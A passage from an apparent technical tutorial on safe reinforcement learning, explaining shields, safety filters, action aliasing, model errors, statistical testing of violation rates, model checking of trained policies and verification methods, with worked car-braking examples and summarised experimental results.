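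Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car with safety filters in place on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds per method. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. Training with this filter produced no violations, and the final return matched or exceeded those of ordinary SAC and Constrained Policy Optimization. In a task that rewarded fast driving around a circle inside a walled square, the car also learned faster with this filter, probably because it wasted less time on driving that led into the walls. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method.

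The theorem assumes that the learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy. It gives no limit on how long this takes, and corrections can make it take longer.

### Action aliasing

In the previous section's example of a car whose controller sets its speed directly, the safeguard limits the car to 5 m/s at d = 10. Suppose the best speed there is 4 m/s, because going faster means braking hard later, which the passengers dislike. If the policy currently proposes 8 m/s, the safeguard reduces it to 5. It would do the same to 7 or 9, so all three proposals have the same result, and the learner gets no signal that it should slow down.

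Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare two ways of connecting a projection safeguard to the learner, and aliasing affects both:

- **The safeguard is part of the environment.** The critic estimates the value of each proposed speed. An accurate critic gives every speed above 5 the same value, so its slope there is zero, and a policy that improves by following the slope stays where it is.
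- **The safeguard is part of the policy.** The algorithm calculates how the executed speed changes with the proposed one. Above the limit, the executed speed is always 5, so this derivative is zero.

When an action has several variables, the learner loses only the part of the signal that points straight out of the allowed set, though it can lose more at a corner.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the safeguard is part of the environment or part of the policy. For A2C, which samples actions from a stochastic policy and learns the values of states instead of actions, the updates are also identical. For TD3, whose policy is deterministic, they expect aliasing to do more damage when the safeguard is part of the policy. An inaccurate critic usually still gives the policy a gradient to follow, but under aliasing the safeguard's derivative is exactly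 zero, however accurate the critic is.

They tested three repairs, all based on the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions:

1. Subtract a multiple of this squared distance from the reward. With a weight of 0.1, proposing 8 m/s costs 0.9 and proposing 7 costs 0.4, so the learner now has a reason to slow down.
2. Add it to the quantity that the policy update minimizes, without changing the reward. This takes effect immediately but ignores later corrections, and it stops pushing once the proposal reaches 5.
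3. Train a second critic to predict all future correction penalties, and use its slope in the policy update. This can move the policy past the edge and into the allowed set.

The first repair applies when the safeguard is in the environment, and the other two apply when it is in the policy. The tests covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs per setup. Without repairs, TD3 did clearly better with the safeguard in the environment on every task except the pendulum, where the two setups were close. Several runs with the safeguard in the policy failed to converge.

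With repairs, at least one version with the safeguard in the policy matched or beat the penalized environment version on all four tasks, but these versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The comparison also used the best of four penalty weights for each method, and on the pendulum a large weight could make the environment version much worse. For most projects, a safeguard in the environment with a small distance penalty is a sensible place to start.

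Of the two policy repairs, the second critic did better on three tasks. The simpler distance term did better in navigation, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles and the best actions are at the edge of the allowed set. Navigation was also the only task where the repairs slightly hurt A2C. One likely reason is that a policy with random variation in its actions keeps overshooting the edge and is penalized each time, even if its average action is right.

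### Differentiable shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) reduces the computation needed to train through the safeguard. It uses a single linear constraint, so a short formula gives both the corrected action and its derivative. An extra training term, the "anticipation loss", pulls the policy's average action towards the corrected one. In simulation, a four-legged robot trained this way coped better with random action errors and pushes than one trained with ordinary PPO or a learned barrier function.

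This shield gives no formal guarantee. Its constraint comes from a group of networks trained to predict whether the robot will fall soon, and it corrects less when those networks disagree, which is when its estimate of the danger is least reliable. If the estimated limit is 5 m/s and the policy proposes 8 m/s, a full correction subtracts 3 m/s. If the networks disagree enough, the shield subtracts only 1.5 m/s, and the robot moves at 6.5 m/s.

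*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts provable safeguards to algorithms that differentiate through the simulator. These algorithms can learn from fewer interactions, but they need a useful derivative from every part of the system, including the safeguard. The paper therefore changes how existing safeguards map unsafe actions to safe ones and how they calculate gradients, and tests the modified safeguards on three control tasks.

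### When the rules put the reward further away

A shield can speed up learning by preventing useless crashes, but it can also make a reward harder to find. Suppose a delivery robot has ten actions and earns a reward of 1 for handing over a parcel. Without rules, a robot that acts at random has a one in ten chance of handing it over on the first step. Now suppose it must first complete three checks in order, and the shield makes it wait whenever it tries to hand over the parcel too early. The chance that its first four actions are the right ones in the right order is one in 10,000. It can still succeed later, but it has to discover much more before it gets any reward. Krasowski and colleagues note that a learner without a safeguard sometimes benefits from unsafe actions because they reveal more about the dynamics.

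The shield's own model can help here. It contains the rules, so a program can use it to count how many required steps remain and reward the robot for progress. The extra reward on each step is γf(next state) − f(current state), the same form as the early warning for irrecoverable states. Let f be 0.1 for each completed check, and 0 after the handover. With γ = 0.9, the robot that makes no mistakes receives:

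| Step | Extra reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| First check | +0.09 | +0.090 |
| Second check | +0.08 | +0.072 |
| Third check | +0.07 | +0.057 |
| Handover | −0.30 | −0.219 |

The robot now gets feedback after the first check. As with the early warning, this feedback adds up to zero, so the best policy stays the same even if the program miscounts the remaining steps. At worst, a miscount slows learning, and the shield still enforces the rules.

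### Removing the safeguard after training

A designer may want to remove the safeguard after training, because it takes computing time on every step and needs an accurate estimate of the state. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing it. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with and without a barrier-function filter. In some versions, they also penalized proposed actions that broke the filter's condition or were far from the corrected action. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 1,000 random test environments.

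| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter failed most of the time once the filter was removed, and did worse than the policy trained without one. The reason is what the learner records during training. If the car's learner stores its own action without a penalty, it learns that holding speed at d = 5 is as good as braking. Without the shield, the car may then hold its speed and crash. The policy trained with neither filter nor penalty had at least experienced collisions, which carried a small penalty in every version of the task.

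Most of the improvement without the filter came from the penalty. The difference between 91.9% and 92.7% is small enough to be due to chance. The gap was wider with random disturbances added to the robot's motion, with 87.6% for the penalty alone and 91.7% for the combination. The filter also prevented violations during training, which the penalty alone did not.

Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty, and ran it without the filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 0.3 m high, where a policy trained without the filter and penalty stumbled. But a success rate of 92.7% in a simple simulation is far from a guarantee. Once the filter is off, safety depends on what the policy has learned, as it does with an ordinary penalty.

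*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) also notes that in shielded training generally, the guarantee covers only the corrected actions, so the shield has to stay in place. The paper tries to make the policy itself safer by alternating between training it on the task and training it to copy corrected versions of its own actions.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the filter and says it is critical to use the same one in training and deployment, because the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. With a different filter, even a safer one, those tactics can trigger corrections again. For example, a car trained with the dry-road shield learns to hold a speed of 3 with six free cells ahead. The wet-road shield requires nine, so the car would still be safe, but the shield would overrule it whenever it tried to hold that speed with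 six, seven or eight.

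## When the model is wrong, too large or missing

A shield needs a model, and writing one is usually the first obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer say this can take considerable effort even with TempestPy. Whoever writes the model has to know a modeling language that many reinforcement learning practitioners don't, and has to understand the system well enough to decide what to leave out of the model.

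The designer can decide what to include in the model by starting from the unsafe set and working backwards. The car's unsafe set depends on d, which depends on v, which depends on the chosen action. A wet road may also change how far the car travels, but the fuel level affects none of these, so the designer can omit it. The designer can also model another driver as an opponent, but this makes the shield more cautious.

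The designer must also convert real measurements into states of the model. Suppose a car is 5.6 cells from the wall and moving at speed 3. If the program rounds the distance to the nearest whole number, the shield receives d = 6 and lets the car hold its speed. The car then needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop, so it hits the wall. To prevent this, the program should round each distance down and each speed up.

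Pranger and Könighofer avoid such mismatches by translating their grid worlds automatically, and they plan to add translations for other software, including the robotics simulator Isaac Lab.

### Too many states

On a road with distances from 0 to 100, the car's model has 101 × 4 = 404 states. Each added variable multiplies this number by the number of values it can take.

| Model | States |
|---|---|
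| Car and wall | 404 |
| Also whether the road is wet | 808 |
| Also one other car, with its own position and speed | 326,432 |
| Also a second car | 132 million |
| Also a third car | 53 billion |

A shield that stores an eight-byte risk for each of the three actions in every state needs about 3 gigabytes with two other cars and 1.3 terabytes with three. The usual sign that a model is too large is that the synthesis program runs out of memory or never finishes. TempestPy has this problem because it stores every state separately, so Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which handle large groups of states together.

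Rules with memory also increase the number of states. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), one rule about colored bombs in a grid needs an automaton with 22 states, which makes the combined model 22 times as large. Learning need not be 22 times slower, because the automaton's response to each event is known, so the program can use one real step to update the learner's estimates for all 22 automaton states. Without these extra updates, learning was slower and the learner broke the rule more often.

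The simplest fix for a model that is too large is to remove variables. The designer can also compute a separate shield for each of the three other cars, which takes about a million states in total instead of 53 billion, and allow only the actions that all three shields allow. But the shield for the car ahead may allow only braking while the shield for the car behind forbids it, so the designer has to prove separately that there is always at least one action all three shields allow.

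### Brakes that act one step late

Suppose the car's brakes act one step late. From speed 3, it travels 3 cells before it starts to slow down, so it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop instead of 3. The original shield still treats d = 3, 4 and 5 as safe at that speed.

At d = 6, the shield lets the car hold its speed because the model predicts that it can stop from d = 3. At d = 3, the shield makes the car brake, but the brakes act one step late. The car moves 3 more cells to d = 0, and on the next step it moves 2 cells into the wall. The proof is still correct for a car whose brakes act immediately.

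A crash after the shield allowed every action is a clear sign that the model is wrong. Engineers can find the error much earlier through conformance checking, which means recording what the real system does and testing whether the model allows it. If the car brakes at d = 50 and v = 3, the model predicts d = 48 and v = 2, but the real car reaches d = 47 and v = 3. A single test far from the wall therefore exposes the delay.

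Passing such tests provides weaker evidence. If 1,000 independent stops produce no mismatch, the engineer can be 95% confident that mismatches occur on fewer than about 0.3% of stops under the same conditions. If all the tests were on dry roads, they provide no evidence about braking on ice.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that, for a rule that only forbids states, the shield remains valid if the model contains every transition that can happen in the real system. The model's probabilities can be wrong, and it can include transitions that never happen, though these make the shield more cautious. But a missing transition, such as the one caused by late brakes, invalidates the guarantee.

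The designer can repair the model by adding a variable that records whether the car was told to brake on the previous step. This doubles the number of states, and the new shield requires 9 free cells instead of 6 to hold a speed of 3.

For smaller errors, the designer can add a disturbance to the model, which is an unknown term with a fixed maximum size. The car in the section on continuous states has brakes that deliver 6 m/s², and its model allows slopes and wind to change this by up to 1 m/s². The designer can set that bound from the largest measured difference between predicted and actual acceleration, plus a margin for conditions that the tests missed. If the true maximum is 2 m/s², the car needs up to 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, but the shield reserves only 10 m.

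### Too much caution

A larger bound covers more errors, but it also shrinks the set of allowed actions.

| Largest disturbance | Road needed to stop from 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 10 m |
| 2 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | 25 m |
| 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| 6 m/s² | No distance is enough |

The form of the uncertainty matters too. If a designer covered late brakes by assuming that the brakes might do nothing on any given step, the worst case would be brakes that never work, and the only safe option would again be to keep the car parked.

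One sign that a safeguard is too cautious is a high intervention rate, the share of steps on which it changes the learner's action. Goodall tested a shield on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the shield intervened on every step. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned a return of 1,000, all from a bonus of 1 per step for staying upright. Its return and safety record looked excellent even though the learned policy never controlled the robot. Goodall attributes the result to the backup controller and the small invariant set around it, so smaller disturbance bounds might not have helped.

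Sometimes synthesis removes the starting state, which means no shield can meet the specification from there. In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds and may let in 6 liters in that time. If the tank held only 5 liters, opening the valve could make the tank overflow, and keeping it closed could let the tank run dry. The designer would have to enlarge the tank or shorten the minimum opening time.

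A shield can also run out of allowed actions and fall back on the least risky action available, even if that action exceeds the risk threshold. The designer should record how often this happens, because the failure is otherwise easy to miss.

To find the cause, the designer can set one disturbance at a time to zero and repeat the synthesis. If the set of safe states grows sharply, that disturbance deserves better measurements. Several changes can then make the shield less restrictive:

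- The designer can make the model more precise, for example by describing a one-step delay instead of brakes that may never work.
- A better backup controller or a longer planning horizon can make more states recoverable. Goodall found that beyond a certain length, planning further ahead has no significant effect on the shield.
- The system can operate under easier conditions. With late brakes, a car at d = 5 can't stop from speed 3, but it can stop from speed 2.
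- If the application tolerates some risk, the designer can accept a small probability of failure.

The designer should not reduce a bound that measurements contradict just to make the synthesis succeed.

How the shield divides an allowed risk among steps also affects which actions it permits. Suppose the car with unreliable brakes is allowed a 5% chance of crashing over 1,000 steps. Dividing this equally allows only 0.005% per step, which prevents the car from holding a speed of 3 even with 9 free cells. Goodall and Belardinelli instead keep a running budget and subtract only the risk of a violation on the next step. Subtracting the risk of all future violations each time would count the same danger repeatedly.

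### When sensors don't show the full state

If the sensors don't reveal the exact state, the shield can keep track of every state the system might be in. Carr and colleagues call this set the belief support. After each action, the shield works out where each possible state could lead, then discards the states that don't fit the new observation. This requires a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not of how likely the transitions are.

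Suppose the car's distance sensor can be off by one cell. At speed 3, a reading of 7 means the true distance d could be 6, 7 or 8. Holding speed is safe in all three cases, so the shield allows it. A reading of 6 means d could be 5, where holding speed is fatal, so the shield makes the car brake. If the car holds its speed after the reading of 7, its new distance is 3, 4 or 5. A reading of 5 would then rule out 3.

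This shield keeps the system out of the unsafe set as long as the model includes every possible transition and describes the sensors correctly. If the system must also reach a goal, the model has to be more accurate, because the only apparent route to the goal could depend on a transition that doesn't really exist. Carr and colleagues prove that the system eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 if the model contains exactly the real transitions and the learner keeps trying every allowed action, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

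They tested the method on six small grid tasks. The table gives the average number of violations per task over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

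Giving an unshielded learner the list of possible states did not make it safe. The shield did little to guide the learner towards its goal. In a task where the learner had to evade a moving robot, a random policy reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In this task the learner could also scan its surroundings to narrow down the possible states, which could make more moves available.

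### Learning the dynamics with a Gaussian process

When no one has a complete model, the shield can learn one from data. Goodall uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a bell-shaped distribution of outcomes instead of a single value. The distribution is wide where the model has little data and narrows as data accumulate.

The method is called recovery-based shielding because it allows an action only if a trusted backup controller could bring the system back to a known invariant set afterward. Each step works as follows:

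1. The learned policy proposes an action, and the Gaussian process predicts the next state.
2. The program predicts the following states under the backup controller. It carries the uncertainty forward by approximating each distribution with a bell curve that has the same average and spread.
3. Around each prediction, it draws a region that should contain the true state with high probability.
4. If all these regions are inside the safe set and the last one is inside the invariant set, the system carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the backup controller's action.
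5. The program stores the result and periodically retrains the Gaussian process. It trains the policy on short simulated runs, where violations do no harm.

Suppose the allowed risk per step is one in 10,000, which corresponds to a margin of 3.72 standard deviations. If the model predicts that the car will stop 4 m from the wall, with a standard deviation of 1.2 m, the edge of the region is 4 − 3.72 × 1.2 = −0.46 m. This is beyond the wall, so the shield rejects the action. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 m, the edge moves to 2.14 m and the shield accepts the action.

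Simulating random outcomes would be much slower. At this level of risk, checking one action would take about 46,000 simulated runs. In a timing test on a cart that balances a pole, choosing an action with a 20-step plan took 1.7 seconds with Goodall's method and 36 seconds with only 5,000 simulated runs. A real cart would probably need a faster version of either. Goodall also expects the calculations to become demanding with more than about 20 state variables.

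The tests covered ten simulated tasks with five training runs each. The table shows four of the tasks, with the return followed by the probability of staying safe at the end of training.

| Task | Gaussian process shield | Shield with exact model | CPO | PPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving up a mountain | 91, 100% | 81, 100% | −30, 99.5% | 73, 88% |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole | 31, 100% | 65, 100% | 152, 98% | 171, 81% |
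| Getting past an obstacle | 23, 100% | 20, 100% | 15, 94% | 34, 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000, 100% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 98% | 624, 0% |

The Gaussian process shield was completely safe at the end of training in all ten tasks, though it lost a lot of reward when the cart had to move. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shield with an exact model faced no noise or disturbances, and CPO and PPO had no backup controller.

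Without a full model, the guarantee is only probabilistic. If the Gaussian process is accurate, a 200-step episode with an allowed risk of one in 10,000 per step should be safe with probability at least 98%. The Gaussian process is inaccurate early in training, and Goodall reports that violations occurred until it had enough data. The safety figures in the table don't include these violations. The algorithm also starts with data from random actions, which could cause further violations on a real machine.

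The guarantee assumes that the predictions follow bell curves. In the simplest obstacle task, statistical tests rejected this for every prediction from step 12 to step 20. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect small departures from a bell curve, so the predictions may still have been good enough. The shield also checks each predicted moment separately. The chance of a violation at some point in the plan can be greater than the chance at any one moment, so the true risk may be somewhat higher than the stated bound implies.

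The designer still needs to know a lot about the system, including the backup controller, its invariant set, the sensor noise and the limits on disturbances. For Hopper, Goodall derived the backup controller from the simulator's dynamics.

### Shielding with uncertain probabilities

In a system with finitely many states, the designer may know what can happen but not how often. Estimating the probabilities from data and treating the estimates as exact is risky. If the car's brakes fail on 1% of attempts, ten tests have a 90% chance of showing no failures, and a shield based on those tests would be built as if the brakes never failed.

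Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a range for each probability instead. Their method has four steps:

1. It samples every action in every state of a simulator and counts the outcomes.
2. It calculates a range that should contain each true probability.
3. It finds the lowest achievable risk from each state, assuming that an opponent picks the worst probabilities within those ranges.
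4. It builds a shield with a risk budget and allows only choices that stay within the budget even against this opponent.

If one of 100 brake tests fails, a 95% range for the failure rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%. If 100 of 10,000 fail, it is about 0.8% to 1.2%. With 6 free cells, holding a speed of 3 is safe only if the brakes then work three times in a row. The worst-case risk, taken from the top of each range, is therefore about 15% after 100 tests and 3.6% after 10,000. A shield with a 5% risk limit would block the action after 100 tests but allow it after 10,000. A full model needs wider ranges, because all of them must be correct at once with 95% confidence.

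Even a large sample can't prove that an outcome is impossible. If the designer doesn't know which transitions exist, they have to assume that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability. With enough samples, it is then unlikely that one is missing from the data.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if all the ranges are correct, every policy the shield allows meets the required level of safety from the first shielded step, both during training and afterward. The guarantee depends on the data, which in their experiments gave at least 95% confidence that all the ranges were correct.

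They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with colored bombs and a Pac-Man game, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With too few samples, the ranges could be so wide that no shield met the required level, as in a slippery version of Pac-Man. Whenever the program could build a robust shield, the shield met the level in tests, and rewards improved as the number of samples grew. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed the level when the number of samples was small or medium. But each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes per training run, which is too few to distinguish 99% safety from 95%.

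The violations happen while the program collects samples. Sampling each of the three actions 20,000 times in each of the car's 404 states would take about 24 million trials, many of which would end in a crash. This is practical in a simulator, but then the guarantee for the real car depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### Learning to follow rules with memory

Goodall and Belardinelli extend recovery-based shielding to regular safety properties, which are rules whose violations a finite automaton can detect. Their method, RECREG, trains one policy to earn reward and another to minimize the probability of breaking the rule. The shield allows an action if that probability is low enough when the second policy takes over right after it. The learner assigns rejected actions a value of zero. The proofs assume that rewards are never negative, so that a rejected action is never valued above an allowed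 one. The media-streaming task below doesn't meet this assumption, because its returns are negative.

RECREG has three versions, which differ in what the designer knows:

- With exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training.
- With a model learned by counting transitions, it holds with high probability after enough visits to every state and action.
- With no model, the learner estimates the risk directly, and the guarantee holds only once those estimates have converged.

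For the learned model, the number of visits needed for each action in each state grows in proportion to

(H/ε)² × S × log(AS/δ)

Here H is the number of steps within which the danger of an unsafe action becomes apparent, and ε is the allowed error in the estimated risk. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed probability that the estimates are wrong. For the car, with H = 3, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 370 million visits for each action in each state, ignoring a constant factor. The formula covers the worst case, and a car whose actions have only a few outcomes would need far fewer. But the visits must include fatal actions, so a learner that starts with no data can get this guarantee only by causing the violations the shield is supposed to prevent.

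The main experiments used small tasks and ten training runs per method. The table gives the return and the share of safe episodes over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Task and required safety | No safeguard | Exact model | Learned model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a bridge, 95% | 0.30, 37% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 99.8% | 1.00, 99.8% |
| Media streaming, 96% | −0.02, 0% | −21.4, 95.1% | −22.9, 98.5% | −21.7, 96.1% |
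| Colored bombs, 99% | 32.7, 0% | 26.3, 99.7% | 23.2, 99.6% | 26.5, 97.9% |
| Small Pac-Man game, 99% | 0.99, 40% | 1.00, 99.7% | 0.06, 98.4% | 0.91, 89.4% |

Not knowing the model hurt the results only a little in the bridge task but a lot in Pac-Man. In Pac-Man, the version with a learned model was almost as safe as required but earned hardly any reward. The version without a model earned much more but broke the rule in about one episode in ten. These figures cover only the end of training, so they leave out most of the violations that occurred during training.

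Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a version that learns from camera images. A neural network learns to predict what will happen, and the shield checks each action against 512 simulated futures. In a Safety Gym task where a robot had to reach goals without entering hazards, the shield reduced violations from 5.6% of steps to 0.5%, which is still 5,000 per million steps, while the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3. An older shield that used the same kind of network did about equally well. The formal guarantee would apply only if the network's predictions were accurate enough, and no one has proved that they are.

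## Testing whether the constraint holds

A final stretch of training without crashes is weak evidence that the constraint holds, whether the designer used hand-tuned penalties or formal synthesis. It leaves out earlier crashes, and the learner may have stopped attempting the task or left most decisions to the safeguard. A designer should report five measures together.

| Measure | What can go unnoticed without it |
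|---|---|
| Violations during training | The learner crashed thousands of times before it became safe |
| Violations afterwards, in new test episodes | The final policy still crashes |
| Task return | The car is safe because it stays parked |
| Intervention rate | The backup controller does most of the work |
| Effort spent on tuning or modeling | The method needed 250 training runs, or a month of an expert's time |

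A controller can be safe in every test and still follow its path poorly. In the lane-keeping task of Yun and colleagues, the vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to either side of the lane's center while staying within 1.8 m of the center. One method they compared, which used a barrier-function filter, was safe in all 10,000 test episodes, with a typical sideways error of 1.75 m. A vehicle that ignored the path and drove straight down the middle would have been just as safe, with an error of 2.5/√2, or about 1.77 m.

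The share of safe episodes also does not measure how severe the violations are. In the same task, Constrained Policy Optimization was safe in 64% of episodes and SAC with a multiplier in 30%, but the worst violation was 77 m with Constrained Policy Optimization and about 1 m with SAC.

Even the definition of "safe" needs checking. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, if its average cost per episode is below 25, so a policy can pass with violations in every episode. PPO with a multiplier was safe in 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but it had the highest return of the safe methods in only two.

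*SB-TRPO* uses a stricter measure, the share of episodes with no violation at all. It also reports a "safe reward", which is the average return counting every episode with a violation as 0. If a policy earns 20 per episode but only 60% of its episodes are safe, its safe reward is about 12. This measure fails when returns are negative, because a violation then raises an episode's score to 0.

Testing a system with its safeguard switched off shows what the policy itself has learned. When Yun and colleagues removed their safeguard from the trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%.

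### What clean test episodes show

If each episode has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others, the probability of n episodes in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

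| Clean episodes | Violation rate they still allow |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

At one minute per episode, 3 million episodes would take a real robot 5.7 years. Tomilin and colleagues' simulator runs about a million steps per second on its faster tasks, so it could simulate 3 million episodes of 1,000 steps in about 50 minutes. The resulting bound would apply only to the simulated robot.

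A test with a violation still gives a bound, but a looser one. After one violation in 1,000 episodes, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.47%. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) instead start by treating every safety probability as equally likely and update this belief after each episode. To be 95% confident that a policy is at least 99% safe, their method needs 298 episodes with no violations, or about 470 with one.

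Tuning can invalidate the 3/n bound. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a violation. If a designer tries 20 penalties, and all 20 resulting policies have this rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes its 1,000 episodes without a violation by luck. Testing the chosen policy on fresh episodes avoids this problem.

The bound also applies only to the policy that was tested. The ten high-penalty lane-keeping policies of Yun and colleagues had perfect records, which is good evidence about those ten. But with only ten successful training runs, the share of future runs that would produce an unsafe policy could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee for their safeguarded policy doesn't depend on how training turns out.

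Starting positions matter because a robot that starts in a random place may rarely get close to an obstacle. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) plans 500 trials of a simulated vehicle from random starting positions and another 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 m from an obstacle. If no trial violated the constraint, the 95% upper confidence bounds on the violation rate would be 0.6% for random starts and 1.2% for close ones.

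### What a proof covers

A proof covers every case in the model, however rare. If the car slides once in a million steps, 1,000 test episodes of 20 steps each will probably contain no slides, but the proof for the wet-road shield covers every slide. The proof does not cover anything the model leaves out or gets wrong, such as the late brakes, so a shielded system also needs testing.

### Model checking a trained policy

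A designer who has a finite model can calculate a trained policy's risk without sampling episodes. The program

1. starts from the initial state and runs the policy to get its action,
2. adds every next state that the model allows after that action, with its probability,
3. repeats this for each new state until it finds no more, and
4. calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

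Checking a trained policy can work when the full model is too large for synthesis, because one policy may reach only a small part of it. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a policy that ordered platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire within five days, and training penalized each unit of unmet demand five times as heavily as each expired unit. The full model had 1,684,220 states, but the policy could reach only 5,209 of the states relevant to running out of platelets.

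The policy learned with the penalty had a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps (100 days in this model). In about half of these cases, stock fell from at least five units to zero in one step, so staff would have had no warning. A policy synthesized from the full model had a risk of about three in ten billion. Confirming that figure by testing would take roughly ten billion episodes without a stockout. The comparison is a little unfair to the penalty method because the learner also had to limit waste.

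Even these exact figures depend on how the model defines the problem. The model subtracts demand and adds deliveries in the same step, so a day when patients go without platelets doesn't count as running out if a delivery follows. The model also caps demand at 20 units a day. Without the cap, demand drawn from the same distribution would exceed 20 units on about one Wednesday in 10,600, and the calculation leaves out those days.

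*COOL-MC* (2022), which introduced the checking tool, assumes no formal relation between the training environment and the model, so the designer has to establish that they match. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random. The extended method works with a network of any size, but only if the policy has no memory and the states and actions are discrete.

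The same kind of analysis can show that a policy does well for the wrong reasons. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy that reached the best possible survival probability in a model of sepsis treatment. Further checks showed that the policy relied mainly on previous doses instead of the patient's current condition, which could make it fail on patients unlike those in the data.

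### Verifying the network over regions of states

When states are continuous, a program can check a policy's decision over a whole region of states at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for every sensor reading within the expected noise.

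One method calculates bounds on the network's output. Suppose the car is moving at speed 3 and its distance reading d can be anything from 3 to 5, where it must brake. A very small network brakes whenever this number is positive:

3.5 + max(0, d − 3) − max(0, d − 1)

The first maximum ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 2 to 4. The program treats them as unrelated and calculates that the result is between −0.5 and 3.5, which is too wide a range to show whether the car always brakes. It then splits the region at d = 4 and gets 0.5 to 2.5 for each half, which proves that the car always brakes. The true result is 1.5 everywhere. Larger networks can need exponentially many splits.

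Other solvers search for a specific state in which the policy chooses the forbidden action, which helps with debugging. A third group maps all such states, so the designer can collect more training data there or add a safeguard. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, computing an exact map took an hour and 46 minutes. An approximate method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

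Each of these checks covers one decision, but together they can prove that a policy is safe for whole trips. If the policy chooses an action the shield would allow whenever the car is in the viability kernel, the car never leaves the kernel. On a road with distances from 0 to 100, the grid version of the car has 400 such states, so a program can run the network on each one. If a policy trained with a penalty passes this check, it needs no shield while it runs, as long as the model is right.

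Without a known invariant set, the program must track every state the system might reach, step by step. Marzari and colleagues note that the estimates become more conservative with more steps, and that this kind of verification has no standard benchmarks.

### SPoRt: a bound that needs no model

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, bound the risk of a new policy before anyone runs it, using tests of an older policy. Suppose the old policy violates the rule in at most a share ε of episodes, each at most T steps long. If the new policy never makes any action more than α times as likely as the old policy does, then

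new violation rate ≤ ε × α^T

The probability of any sequence of states and actions that ends in a violation includes one factor per step for the policy's choice, and each of these factors grows at most α-fold. The remaining factors describe the environment and stay the same, so they don't need to be known. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences gives the bound.

During training, the method replaces the new policy's distribution over actions with the closest one that respects α, and runs only this limited version. The old policy needs some randomness, because an action it never takes remains forbidden.

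Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. About 10,000 episodes with the old policy gave ε = 0.9%, with 99.99999% confidence. To keep T small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and shortened the episodes to 21 steps.

With α = 1.12, the bound is 0.9% × 1.12²¹, or about 10%, and the robot reached the goal only 2.1% faster. With α = 1.25, the bound is close to 100%. In a 1,000-step episode, even α = 1.01 would multiply the old rate by about 21,000.

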